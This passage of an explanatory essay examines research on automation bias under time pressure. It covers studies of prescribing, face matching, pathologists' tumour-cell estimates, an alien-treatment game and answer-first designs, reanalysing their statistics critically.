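Another possible explanation is that catching the error caused the higher load. A student who suspects that a medicine is unsafe has to look it up, compare it with the patient's history and decide what to do, while a student who suspects nothing can move on. The same pattern appeared when there were no alerts, so it can't be specific to automation. The finding is a problem for the simple claim that load causes automation bias, but it doesn't show that a lower load makes people careless.

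### The 26 per cent figure

A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt combined results from a few healthcare experiments and estimated that people who received wrong advice from decision support made incorrect clinical decisions 26 per cent more often than people who received no advice (a risk ratio of 1.26). People who write about medical software often cite this figure.

The 26 per cent increase is relative. If doctors without advice get 20 decisions in 100 wrong, doctors given wrong advice get about 25 wrong. The estimate covers only cases in which the advice was wrong, so it does not show how decision support affects errors across all decisions.

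The average ratio of 1.26 is a poor guide to any particular system, because the ratio varied widely even within the prescribing experiment. Across all cases, including the interrupted ones, students missed the unsafe medicine 77.8 per cent of the time with incorrect support and 49.1 per cent without alerts, a ratio of about 1.6. The ratio for leaving out a safe medicine was almost 9, mainly because students rarely made that mistake without a false alert.

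Romeo and Conti cite the same 2012 review for the claim that workload and time pressure make people rely more on automation. The 26 per cent figure doesn't support that claim, because it doesn't measure the effect of workload.

### Unable to check, or unwilling to

Romeo and Conti distinguish two explanations for automation bias. One is that people lack the capacity to check because their other tasks take up their attention and working memory. The other is that people could check but use the aid to save effort, a tendency psychologists sometimes call being a "cognitive miser".

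The remedy for the tired manager depends on which explanation is right. If she has no capacity left, urging her to be careful will do little, and she should wait until morning. If she is saving effort, it might be enough to tell her that she will have to justify the warning to Ben and show him the emails behind it.

Both explanations predict that busier people will check less, so it is hard to tell which is right. People may have less attention left for checking (the capacity account), or they may still have enough but find checking more of a burden (the effort-saving account). An experiment that only increases workload therefore can't distinguish the two, even if errors rise sharply.

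A better experiment would vary workload and the reward for accuracy independently. Suppose medical students prescribe while remembering either two digits or eight, and half of each group earns a bonus for every unsafe medicine they catch. Without the bonus, students remembering eight digits miss 75 out of 100 unsafe medicines. If the bonus reduces this to 45, the students were able to catch many of the medicines they missed without it. If the bonus helps students with two digits but not those with eight, lack of capacity becomes the better explanation. The two-digit group is needed because a bonus that fails with eight digits might be too small to motivate anyone.

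Measuring spare capacity while people work would also help. Researchers could, for instance, ask participants to press a key whenever they hear a tone. Someone who responds quickly but never opens the drug reference probably has attention to spare.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* mentions earlier experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed to reject wrong advice but followed the advice anyway, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". These people may have been too busy to take in what they read, or they may have glanced at it only to confirm a decision they had already made. A log of what they looked up would not show which of these happened.

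The existing evidence somewhat supports saving effort as at least part of the explanation. Participants in the 1993 flight simulation monitored better when the system's reliability kept changing, even though they had just as much to do. Skitka's students followed fewer wrong instructions after they learned about commission errors, which is hard to explain if they had no capacity to check. The prescribing students who missed errors also reported less load. But this evidence is indirect, and none of these experiments varied workload and motivation together.

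Both explanations are most likely right for different people and situations. A pilot in an emergency may have no attention left for another gauge. The medical students had no deadline and a reference book one click away, so it is much less plausible that most of them couldn't use it.

### Deadlines and older decision aids

A deadline can prevent people from checking automated advice even if their attention is otherwise free. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) asked people to look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid, and varied the time available and the aid's reliability. Participants with less time depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

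In drone tasks like this one, people with plenty of time tended to overrule a highly reliable aid, and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Later work suggested the benefit of time pressure appears only when the target is hard to find. That makes sense, because people who can easily see the target have little to gain from advice.

People may also ask for more help under pressure without changing how they solve the problem. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants plan missile strikes by matching missiles to missions, and tightened the time limits towards the end. Under the tighter limits, participants used the automation significantly more often, but their strategies did not change significantly.

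According to Salat, participants in Rieger and Manzey's 2022 luggage-screening study worked either alone or with decision support, and had 4.5 or 9 seconds for each image. Salat cites the study as part of the evidence that time pressure affects the use of automated advice, but does not say that people relied on the advice less, so this account does not contradict Rice and colleagues. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites luggage-screening research as evidence of greater reliance under time pressure.

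The clearer difference is in performance. Hua and colleagues describe a luggage-screening study in which time pressure harmed the performance of people who worked alone but not of people who had an aid. In the drone task, time pressure improved performance when the aid was reliable. Both results are compatible with people relying more on the aid.

Several features of the tasks could account for the difference. One is how often people follow the aid when they are not hurried. A deadline that makes people follow a good aid more often could improve their decisions a lot if they would otherwise keep overruling it, but not if they already follow it. The aid's reliability and the difficulty of the images also matter, as does whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgement, since advice that comes first can change where they look.

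Researchers can observe some of people's searching directly. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) covered each X-ray image so that participants had to uncover it with the mouse, and gave them either 5 or 10 seconds. Hua and colleagues also cite a study of medical X-rays in which people searched less when they had both a deadline and an aid. This reduced searching is better evidence that the aid replaced their own search than agreement with its advice would be.

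### Faces that disappear after two seconds

Hua and colleagues studied advice more like that of modern AI. They asked 129 people whether two photographs, shown for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, were of the same person. Participants gave a first answer, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3 per cent of the time. The researchers made the system err on some of the pairs that a real neural network had found hardest.

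The system helped most when people had least time. Based on averages reported by Hua and colleagues, accuracy rose from about 63 to 78 per cent when people had 2 seconds, and from about 68 to 80 per cent when they had 10. People changed their answer on 17.7 per cent of trials with 2 seconds and 14.8 per cent with 10.

Hurried people weren't necessarily more willing to defer. With 2 seconds, their first answers were wrong about 15 per cent more often than with 10 seconds, so they disagreed more often with a mostly correct system and had more occasions to switch. They switched about 20 per cent more often, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the extra mistakes could explain most of that increase.

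When the system was wrong, its advice reduced the number of correct answers by 44 per cent with a 2-second limit and by 31 per cent with a 10-second limit. These losses are negative consultations. The difference between the time limits was not statistically significant, but the system made only two errors under each limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces showed a similar overall pattern, but none of the predicted effects was significant.

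Participants also had no way to check the advice, because the photographs were gone by the time it appeared. They could rely only on their memory of the faces, their confidence and what they knew about the system's accuracy. When their first answer had been a guess, they changed it on 30 per cent of trials if the system was right and on 33 per cent if it was wrong. The medical students could have opened the drug reference, and the manager can still open the emails. A deadline might do more damage in their cases, because it would take away the chance to check.

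## Pathologists estimating tumour cells against a ten-second countdown

Doctors who use AI usually see its advice beside the thing they are judging, and they often have to give a number instead of a yes or no. Rosbach and colleagues studied this situation with 28 people who work with pathology samples, of whom 25 were pathologists and 15 had more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a piece of tissue were tumour cells, with and without AI advice and with and without a countdown.

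Laboratories need to know the percentage of tumour cells in a sample because they test tumours for mutations that help doctors choose a treatment. If a sample contains too few tumour cells, the test can miss a mutation. Counting every cell would be more accurate but would take too long, so pathologists estimate by eye. This is difficult because tumour cells are often much larger than the healthy cells around them, so a tumour that fills half the picture may contain far fewer than half the cells.

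Pathologists often disagree about the percentage of tumour cells on a slide, even without AI or a deadline. In *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer*, two pathologists assessed 136 slides and differed by more than 20 percentage points on 37 per cent of them. Agreement is worst for borderline samples, according to *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis*. A small error on these samples can change what the laboratory does. In *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* (2014), nine pathologists estimated percentages on lung slides. The researchers treated less than 20 per cent tumour cells as too few for a reliable test, but 38 per cent of the estimates for slides below that limit put them above it.

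### Two rounds, two weeks apart

Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images alone, then repeated the task on the same images two weeks later with AI advice. In each round, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a companion paper on the same 28 people, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) explain how they chose the limit. They had calculated that entering an answer takes about seven seconds, but pilot testers found that too short, so the researchers set the limit at the fastest tester's average time. After three-quarters of the time had passed, the image and any AI advice blurred. Participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended, so it limited their viewing time more strictly than their thinking time.

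The advice came from a real AI model that the researchers had trained to detect cells in breast cancer images. It was highly accurate on about half of the study's images and made substantial errors on the rest. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report on the experiment, reproduces the screen participants saw. The model's percentage appeared beside the tissue and again in the question asking for an estimate, so participants could hardly overlook it. They could check the advice by displaying coloured dots that marked the cells the model had detected.

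Participants made their first estimates two weeks before they saw the advice, so they did not have to commit to an estimate just before seeing it. This is closer to ordinary work than the usual design. But the same person might have given a different estimate on the later day even without AI, which complicates most of the results.

### Smaller errors and 38 reversals

Estimates were closer to the true percentage with AI. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

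| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| With AI | 11.74 | 12.23 |

The overall improvement with AI was statistically significant. It looks larger under the countdown, at about 3.1 points compared with 1.8 without it, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.46). Everyone did the AI round second, so practice may account for part of the improvement.

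Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure. They give 25 per cent as the share of tumour cells required for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, participants moved their estimate across this threshold to the model's side. The change made the estimate correct 29 times and incorrect 38 times. Of these 38 negative consultations, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without it.

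Average error could fall even though more of these switches were wrong than right, because error depends on an estimate's distance from the true figure, while a switch only records that the estimate crossed the line. If the true figure is 45 per cent, moving from 65 to 50 removes 15 points of error without going near the line, while moving from 22 to 27 crosses it with a change of only 5 points. The 67 switches also exclude people who moved away from the model's side, so they do not show whether participants made more correct classifications overall with AI or without it.

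Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7 per cent, which is the 38 cases divided by all 560 assessments. Many of those assessments could never have become negative consultations, because the model's estimate was on the correct side of the line or the participant's first estimate was already on the wrong side. The 7 per cent is therefore not the chance that wrong advice will mislead a pathologist. As an invented example, if the model were on the wrong side for 5 of the 20 images, 140 assessments would involve wrong advice. If participants had been right on their own in 100 of those, they would have given up a correct answer 38 per cent of the time. The 7 per cent is also hard to compare with the 6 to 11 per cent that Rosbach and colleagues cite from other medical fields, unless those studies used the same denominator.

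### The pull of the AI's figure

People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen, which psychologists call anchoring. Rosbach and colleagues measured it with a variant of the weight of advice. They divided the distance between a pathologist's first and final estimates by that distance plus the distance between the final estimate and the advice. This equals the ordinary weight of advice when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

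They also used a regression to predict each final estimate from the participant's own earlier estimate and the model's figure. Without the countdown, the coefficient was 0.57 for the participant's estimate and 0.41 for the model's. With the countdown, the two were almost equal, at 0.50 and 0.48.

Participants seem to have moved further towards good advice than towards bad, although these averages don't show it. The coefficient for the model's figure was 0.74 when that figure was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away, so participants discounted worse advice but did not ignore it.

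The contrast probably exaggerates how well the pathologists could tell good advice from bad. Sorting cases this way puts many of the worst first estimates in the group with good advice. A pathologist whose first estimate was 30 points out would probably do better on a second look even without AI, and would then be closer to an accurate model's estimate without having recognised that it was accurate.

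AI advice also affects pathologists working without a countdown. Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, asked 69 pathologists at an online seminar to score ten images alone and then again with an AI estimate. Participants changed 69 per cent of their scores, and 71 per cent of those changes moved the score closer to the truth. Even when they rated the AI as unhelpful, they usually changed their score.

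On one of the ten images, the AI estimated 39 per cent when the true figure was 49. With its advice, the pathologists' average moved slightly further from the truth, from 41.3 to 40.2, while the spread of their scores around that average halved. A hospital that judged the AI by how well its pathologists agreed would have wrongly concluded that it helped on this image.

### An estimate close to the threshold

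A small change in reliance can alter a decision when the final estimate is near the 25 per cent threshold for sequencing. Suppose a pathologist's own estimate is 15 per cent and the AI's is 35. At the average reliance without a countdown, the final estimate is 15 + 0.48 × 20 = 24.6 per cent, so the sample is unsuitable. At the average reliance with the countdown, it is 15 + 0.54 × 20 = 25.8 per cent, so the sample is suitable.

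If the true figure is 30 per cent, the pathologist's extra reliance on the AI has corrected a mistake. But if it is 20 per cent, the pathologist has sent an inadequate sample for testing because of that reliance. The test may then miss a mutation, and the patient's doctors may rule out a drug that would have worked.

The example shows how the shift could matter, but it did not appear to produce more wrong decisions in the study, since the number of negative consultations was the same with and without the countdown. This may be because the effect was small. In the example, the extra reliance moved the final estimate by only 1.2 points, even though the AI and the pathologist were 20 points apart. A change of that size affects the decision only when the estimate is already within about a point of the decision threshold, and there may have been very few such estimates among the 280 assessments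 in each condition. Real participants also didn't all move about halfway towards the AI's estimate. The average of 0.54 could come from some people ignoring the advice and others copying it.

### Whether the mistakes were worse

Negative consultations were no more frequent under the countdown, but the estimates in them were less accurate, with an average error of 27.79 points compared with 19.42 without the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, and suggest that this was because the pathologists relied more on the AI.

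The evidence for this is weak. Each average comes from 19 cases, and the researchers present them as descriptive statistics without a significance test. The errors varied widely, with standard deviations of about 17 and 21 points. Even if all 38 cases were independent, the difference of 8.4 points would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The cases are probably not independent, because the same person or the same difficult image can appear more than once.

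The increase in reliance also seems too small to explain the difference. Rosbach and colleagues report that average reliance within the negative consultations was 0.58 without the countdown and 0.65 with it. If everyone's reliance rose by 0.07, a person whose first estimate was 50 points away from the advice would end up only 3.5 points closer to it. Even a gap of 100 points, the largest possible, would add only 7 points of error. Some of the difference must have another source unless reliance rose most where the advice was furthest off. For example, the model may have made larger errors on the images that happened to produce negative consultations under the countdown.

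### Pathologists who change their minds anyway

No group in this experiment did the second round without AI, so it is unclear how many estimates would have changed anyway. Pathologists do not always give the same answer twice. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, pathologists on a training course scored 15 samples for a protein that helps doctors decide on immunotherapy, then scored them again on another day, which gave 4,441 pairs of scores. The score crossed a cutoff of 50 per cent in 8.6 per cent of pairs and a cutoff of 1 per cent in 4.1 per cent.

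At the higher of these rates, 560 repeated assessments would include about 48 reversals without any AI. Only some of those would change a right answer to a wrong one on an image that the model also got wrong, so inconsistency probably doesn't explain all 38 negative consultations. It could explain a fair number, especially because tumour-cell estimates vary so much. But the protein scores come from a different task, and the course itself may have changed how people scored.

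Inconsistency also distorts the reliance measure, which records how far people moved but not in which direction. A pathologist might estimate 30 per cent, ignore advice of 50, and happen to write 40 the second time. Her reliance would be 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. If she happened to write 20 instead, she would have moved away from the advice, but her reliance would still be 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25. Chance variation therefore never averages out to zero, and the average score rises as the variation grows. If she varied by 16 points instead of 10, the two scores would be 0.8 and about 0.31.

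A countdown could thus raise measured reliance just by making people's estimates more erratic, which is quite plausible here because unaided estimates were less accurate under the countdown. The regression has a related weakness. If a hurried first estimate poorly reflects what the pathologist sees in the tissue, it will also poorly predict their second estimate. The model's figure will then seem more influential partly because it follows the true percentage, which the pathologist is also trying to estimate.

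The AI very likely had some influence on participants, and the greater reliance under the countdown may well be real. To measure these effects, the researchers would need a second group that repeated all 20 images without AI advice, with the same countdown on half of them. They could then calculate that group's apparent reliance on the advice it never saw and subtract it from the first group's. For instance, if the second group made 15 reversals of the same kind as the 38, about 23 could be attributed to the AI.

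The countdown also differs from the time pressure in a hospital, which, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, comes from the number of specimens waiting. A pathologist with 60 slides to finish by the evening can spend ten seconds on an easy one and five minutes on a borderline one, which the countdown did not allow. She may also be tired by the fortieth slide, and the experiment did not reproduce that fatigue. The researchers attribute the greater reliance to strain on people's mental resources, but they manipulated time pressure and did not measure cognitive load.

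### Experience and confidence

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four bands, from less than 5 years of experience to more than 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 from each band to the next. At that rate, reliance would be about 0.18 lower in the most experienced band than in the least experienced, three times the difference between the countdown conditions. But only two participants had less than 5 years of experience, so the estimate depends mostly on comparisons among those with 5 or more.

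Frei and colleagues found no significant difference between experience groups in how much pathologists changed their scores. Pathologists with more than 20 years of experience felt more confident in their scores, but experience was not associated with greater accuracy. Frei and colleagues suggest that pathologists get little training or feedback on this task in routine work. If so, the lower reliance of experienced pathologists in the countdown experiment may reflect confidence more than skill, and could lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. Neither study directly replicates the other, though. The AI's estimates in the seminar were usually within a few points of the truth, and participants saw them soon after giving their own scores.

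Participants who felt surer of their first-round estimates relied slightly less on the AI in the second round, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale (p = 0.050). But those who felt surer of their estimates with AI had relied on it more, by 0.08 for each point.

Average confidence rose from 3.30 without AI to 3.64 with it. Among estimates made with AI, it was almost the same with the countdown (3.63) as without it (3.65), so participants did not seem to feel less sure of their estimates when hurried. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that confidence in the presence of AI may increase dependence on it. It is at least as likely that dependence increases confidence, because participants rated their confidence after entering the estimate, when being close to the model's number gave them a reason to feel reassured.

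### When the AI makes the same mistake

AI advice can also do harm by reinforcing an existing error. If the true figure is 15 per cent, a pathologist who estimates 30 and then sees an AI estimate of 35 may take this as independent support for the wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation and treat it as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits existing beliefs. This example can't count as a negative consultation because the pathologist's first estimate was already on the wrong side of the 25 per cent threshold.

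One analysis covered 216 cases in which the first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. For every extra point between the first estimate and the AI's figure, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's figure.

People with no confirmation bias would produce the same pattern. Suppose everyone moves 40 per cent of the way towards any advice. A person who starts 10 points away ends 6 points away, and a person who starts 50 points away ends 30 points away. Both give the advice the same weight, but the final distance still rises in proportion to the starting distance.

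The researchers compared the two time conditions only on this measure, which fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. They concluded that time pressure seemed to weaken confirmation bias. But the measure would fall by the same amount if people moved 44 per cent of the way towards the advice with the countdown and 35 per cent without it. The fall therefore probably reflects the same increase in reliance, not a separate benefit of being hurried.

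Rosbach and colleagues recognised that a fixed weight could produce the basic pattern, and ran another analysis to rule this out. Among people whose first estimate was more than 5 points from the truth, the AI's coefficient was 0.60 when its figure was similarly wrong and within 15 points of theirs, compared with 0.43 when it was further away. This is the right comparison, but the first coefficient is very imprecise (standard error 0.17) because the influences of two nearly equal numbers are hard to separate. The difference between the coefficients is about as large as its own standard error.

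Confidence differed more noticeably, averaging 3.87 out of 5 when the AI made the same mistake as the participant and 3.24 when its estimate was far from theirs. The researchers did not test this difference, and some images may have led both people and the model to confident errors. Still, it suggests that a study that records only changed answers could miss an important effect of AI advice. Likewise, a manager who already blames Ben might read a summary that also blames him and keep the same opinion with much less doubt.

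## The timing of AI advice in tasks done against the clock

AI advice can reach people before they have formed an opinion or after they have given a first answer. The order may matter more under a deadline, because time spent on a first answer can't be spent checking the advice. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders in an online game in which participants played doctors to sick aliens.

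### Prescribing for sick aliens

Participants solved a logic puzzle for each alien, using its symptoms and a set of rules that applied only to that alien to choose from five medicines. One rule, for example, was that brain fog led to low blood pressure, and another was that an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure needed tranquillisers. Two of the medicines were correct, but one of them treated more of the symptoms. Participants scored 1 for the better medicine, 0.5 for the second-best and 0 for any other.

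The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, the second-best 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent, so it would have averaged 0.70 on its own. Each recommendation came with a short explanation naming an intermediate symptom, such as low blood pressure, which participants could check against the rules.

One group saw the recommendation together with the puzzle ("advice first"). Another group answered alone, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer ("answer first"). A third group got a random mixture of advice first, answer first and no advice, and a fourth got no advice. Participants under time pressure saw two clocks. One covered the whole session, and the other allowed 60 seconds for each alien, plus 20 seconds to reconsider after a first answer. The second clock turned red at zero, but participants could continue.

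In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. The clocks did not significantly increase overreliance in the advice-first group (p = 0.13). But people kept working fast after the clocks disappeared, so the blocks without clocks were a poor comparison. So in a second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave 316 new participants a single 20-minute session, either with or without clocks. They measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that people accepted.

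| | Score, no clocks | Score, clocks | Seconds per puzzle, no clocks | Seconds per puzzle, clocks | Overreliance, no clocks | Overreliance, clocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |
| Mixture | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 50% | 44% |

Without clocks, the three groups with advice did not differ significantly on any of these measures. With clocks, the advice-first group was faster and overrelied on the advice more than the other two, but scored about the same.

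Overreliance in this group rose by 18 percentage points, but the score fell by only 0.03. This is partly because only 40 per cent of recommendations were imperfect, so the increase affected about 7 puzzles in 100. Half of the imperfect recommendations were also second-best medicines worth 0.5, and hurried people without advice averaged only 0.51. Copying a second-best medicine therefore lowered their score very little, although it counted as overreliance just as copying a wrong one did.

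At the average times and scores in the table, a person under time pressure would solve about 29 puzzles in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points with advice first, compared with about 22 puzzles and 17 points with answer first. Without time pressure, both arrangements would earn about 12 points in the same period. Advice first was the most productive arrangement under time pressure, even though it caused the most overreliance. An emergency department could not draw the same conclusion so easily, because a wrong treatment can leave a patient worse off than a longer wait would, whereas in the game a wrong treatment scored nothing.

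### Spotting people who overrely early on

Swaroop and colleagues also asked whether people who overrely on AI at the start keep doing so. They split participants into a more and a less overreliant half twice, by behaviour in the first ten minutes and by behaviour in the last ten. The first split predicted the second well above chance, with and without clocks. The test statistics imply that about two-thirds of participants stayed in the same half, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

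This is moderate consistency. The true figure could be higher, because each person saw only about three to six imperfect recommendations in ten minutes, so luck must have put some people in the wrong half. It could also be lower, because each person kept the same type of assistance throughout and the analysis appears to combine all three types. Some people may have overrelied consistently because they always saw the advice first.

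How much people overrely on AI without a deadline may not predict how much they do so under one. In the first experiment, overreliance in the opening block predicted overreliance in the remaining blocks among people who started with a deadline, but not among those who started without one. The second group had only 41 people, so the experiment could have missed a real connection.

The less overreliant half scored higher than both the AI alone and people without advice, partly by construction, because people who accept fewer bad recommendations tend to score higher. The mixture group's results on hard puzzles under time pressure are more useful. The more overreliant people averaged 55 per cent when they saw the advice first and 70 per cent when they answered first, while the less overreliant people gained no accuracy from answering first. A system could therefore observe someone for a few minutes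 and require them to answer before seeing advice only if they accept too much bad advice. The researchers present this as exploratory, and it probably rests on about two dozen overreliant people. An employer would also need cases with known answers to find out who overrelies.

### Less time before the advice, or less time after it

People were under time pressure throughout the alien game, so the results cannot show which stage of the decision suffered. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated two stages. They limited the time people had to give a first answer without AI (observation time) and the time they had to weigh the AI's suggestion before settling on an answer (final decision time). Participants did spatial reasoning and count estimation tasks.

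The effect of observation time depended on the task. Participants were more likely to follow the AI when they had more time for the final decision. Swaroop and colleagues likewise describe the result as less decision time usually leading to less reliance. The study is therefore evidence against the general claim that time pressure makes people defer to AI.

A likely reason is that hurried participants tended to keep whichever answer came first, their own or the AI's. Someone who decides before seeing contrary advice has to think again to switch, and a short deadline leaves little time for that. When the advice comes first, rejecting it takes the extra thought.

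The account fits several results. The hurried advice-first group in the alien game accepted more bad recommendations. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues had given their own estimates two weeks before they saw the AI's, so they had no fresh answer to defend. They seemed to rely on the AI more under the countdown. The answer-first group fits less well, since its overreliance rose slightly under time pressure. But its members also had to hurry their first answers, which may have made them less sure and readier to switch.

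van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis, offers some evidence about how this might work. Seventy-four people judged patterns resembling QR codes with advice from either an AI or a human, and the advice was right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. The analysis used a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as evidence building up from a starting point until it reaches one of two answers. Advice mainly moved the starting point, so people needed less evidence to agree with it than to disagree.

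However, the effect of time pressure depended on how accurate the AI was. When participants had enough time, they tended to go against the AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Time pressure weakened this tendency but did not make them rely more on the AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Even the less accurate AI did better than chance, so going against it was a mistake, and time pressure may have helped participants in this respect.

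### Making people answer first

A 2021 study of cognitive forcing by Buçinca and colleagues popularized the idea that having people answer before they see the AI's advice could prevent overreliance. They gave people a task about nutritional choices and tested several designs, including one that required a first answer and one that showed the AI's input only on request. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing a recommendation and its explanation at once. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than people who don't, which is a weakness in a remedy meant for people who skip such thinking.

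Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, point out that the 2021 study reported combined results for its designs, so it is hard to tell how well advice on request worked by itself. They tested delayed advice in three experiments with no deadline, in which people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5 per cent of the pairs.

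In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's advice automatically for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They asked for it on only 27 per cent of those pairs. When they asked, they tended to follow it, presumably because they were unsure. When they didn't ask, they did better on pairs the AI got wrong and worse on pairs it got right. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

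In another experiment, 86 people first judged each pair of faces without advice. They saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then switch. The table compares their mistakes per 100 decisions under this arrangement with those they made when the advice always appeared alongside the faces.

| | Advice alongside the faces | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right advice | 5.58 | 4.01 |
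| Followed wrong advice they had seen | 2.12 | 0.90 |
| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its advice | – | 1.92 |
| All mistakes | 7.70 | 6.83 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance, but that people then also reject more correct advice. This is true of the cases where participants disagreed with the AI. When the AI was right and a participant's first answer was wrong, the participant kept that answer 41 per cent of the time. But when advice appeared alongside every pair, most of the pairs were easy, and participants would have agreed with the advice anyway. It is therefore misleading to compare how often participants followed the advice they saw when it was delayed and when it appeared with every pair.

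Across all the pairs, participants with selective advice rejected the right answer less often but shared the AI's mistakes more often, on 2.82% of decisions compared with 2.12%. The additional shared mistakes came from pairs on which the participant and the AI independently made the same mistake. The system showed no advice in these cases, so the participant had no reason to look again. The difference in total mistakes was not statistically significant.

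People were quite good at judging the disagreements they saw. They switched answers in 59 per cent of cases when the AI was right and in 16 per cent when it was wrong. With no deadline and both faces still in view, they could look again before deciding. With less time to do so, they might keep more of their wrong first answers, as the findings by Cao and colleagues suggest.

People may also value advice more when it is scarce. In the alien game, people who weren't under time pressure accepted more bad advice when it came first on only some puzzles than when it came first on every puzzle. Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect. They did not find it under time pressure, perhaps because hurried people were already relying heavily on the advice.

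A first answer is useful only if it comes from looking at the evidence. The aliens' symptoms and the two faces were on the screen, but the manager's evidence is spread over forty emails. If she had to record her view of the quarrel before opening them, she would probably blame Ben because she was already annoyed with him, and she would then have a prejudice to defend. To benefit from the requirement, she would have to read at least the most important emails first, which is the work she wanted the summary to spare her.

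### Explanations as more material to read

An explanation might help hurried people check advice, or it might just give them more to read. It is most likely to save time when people can check the explanation faster than they can solve the problem themselves. In the alien game, a participant could look up the intermediate symptom in the rules and confirm part of the reasoning within seconds. But every recommendation came with an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much the explanations helped.

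*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations that were harder to verify. Two hundred people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI was right only half the time, which made its advice no better than chance.

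Over the twelve cars, participants averaged about 1.0 negative consultations and 0.6 changes in the right direction. The correlations that Matschak and colleagues report imply that people with explanations had roughly 0.3 more negative consultations than those without, and less than 0.1 more changes in the right direction. In a sample of this size, the difference of 0.3 (a correlation of 0.105) could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think explanations helped, and only weak evidence that they did harm.

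Matschak and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that explanations help people notice errors but also encourage them to hand over the decision. They base this on questionnaires that participants completed after the task. Explanations made the AI seem more transparent. People who found it more transparent also thought it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more negative consultations. After controlling for both beliefs, greater perceived transparency was associated with fewer negative consultations.

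This is plausible, but only the explanations were randomly assigned. Participants who had just changed several answers to match the AI may have described it as competent to justify the changes. In that case the beliefs would result from relying on the AI, and encouraging people to feel more responsible might not change what they do.

The experiment also does not settle whether explanations overload people, because participants had no deadline and the researchers did not measure cognitive load and kept the explanations short to avoid overload. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) combined explanations with time limits and financial incentives, and found that some combinations improved people's use of advice while others made it worse.

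The kind of explanation seems to matter. In one of the face-matching experiments, Kokje and colleagues offered a similarity score for each pair as well as the AI's answer. Participants asked for the score on only 13 per cent of the pairs where they had the choice, apparently when they already doubted the AI, and seeing it did not improve their decisions. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition*, found that feature-based explanations increased overreliance without improving decisions, while example-based ones improved performance.

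People can do little to test an AI's answer with a similarity score of 62 per cent, or with a note that high mileage lowered a car's predicted price. The manager would have the same problem if the summary described Ben as unreliable because of "a pattern of poor communication". A quotation from one of his emails, with the date and a link, would take more space on the screen but might save her time, because she could check it.

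### When a first answer is worth the time

Whether to require people to answer before they see the AI's advice depends on how often the AI is right, how people respond to its advice and how much time the requirement takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clerk has two hours to decide refund claims. If the clerk sees the advice first, each claim takes one minute, and the clerk decides 95 per cent of claims correctly when the AI is right and 40 per cent when it is wrong. If the clerk answers first, each claim takes a minute and a half. The clerk then rejects more bad advice, deciding 60 per cent of claims correctly when the AI is wrong, but also rejects more good advice, deciding only 90 per cent correctly when it is right.

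Leaving time aside, the requirement gains 20 percentage points on claims the AI gets wrong and loses 5 on claims it gets right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the change in the clerk's accuracy is

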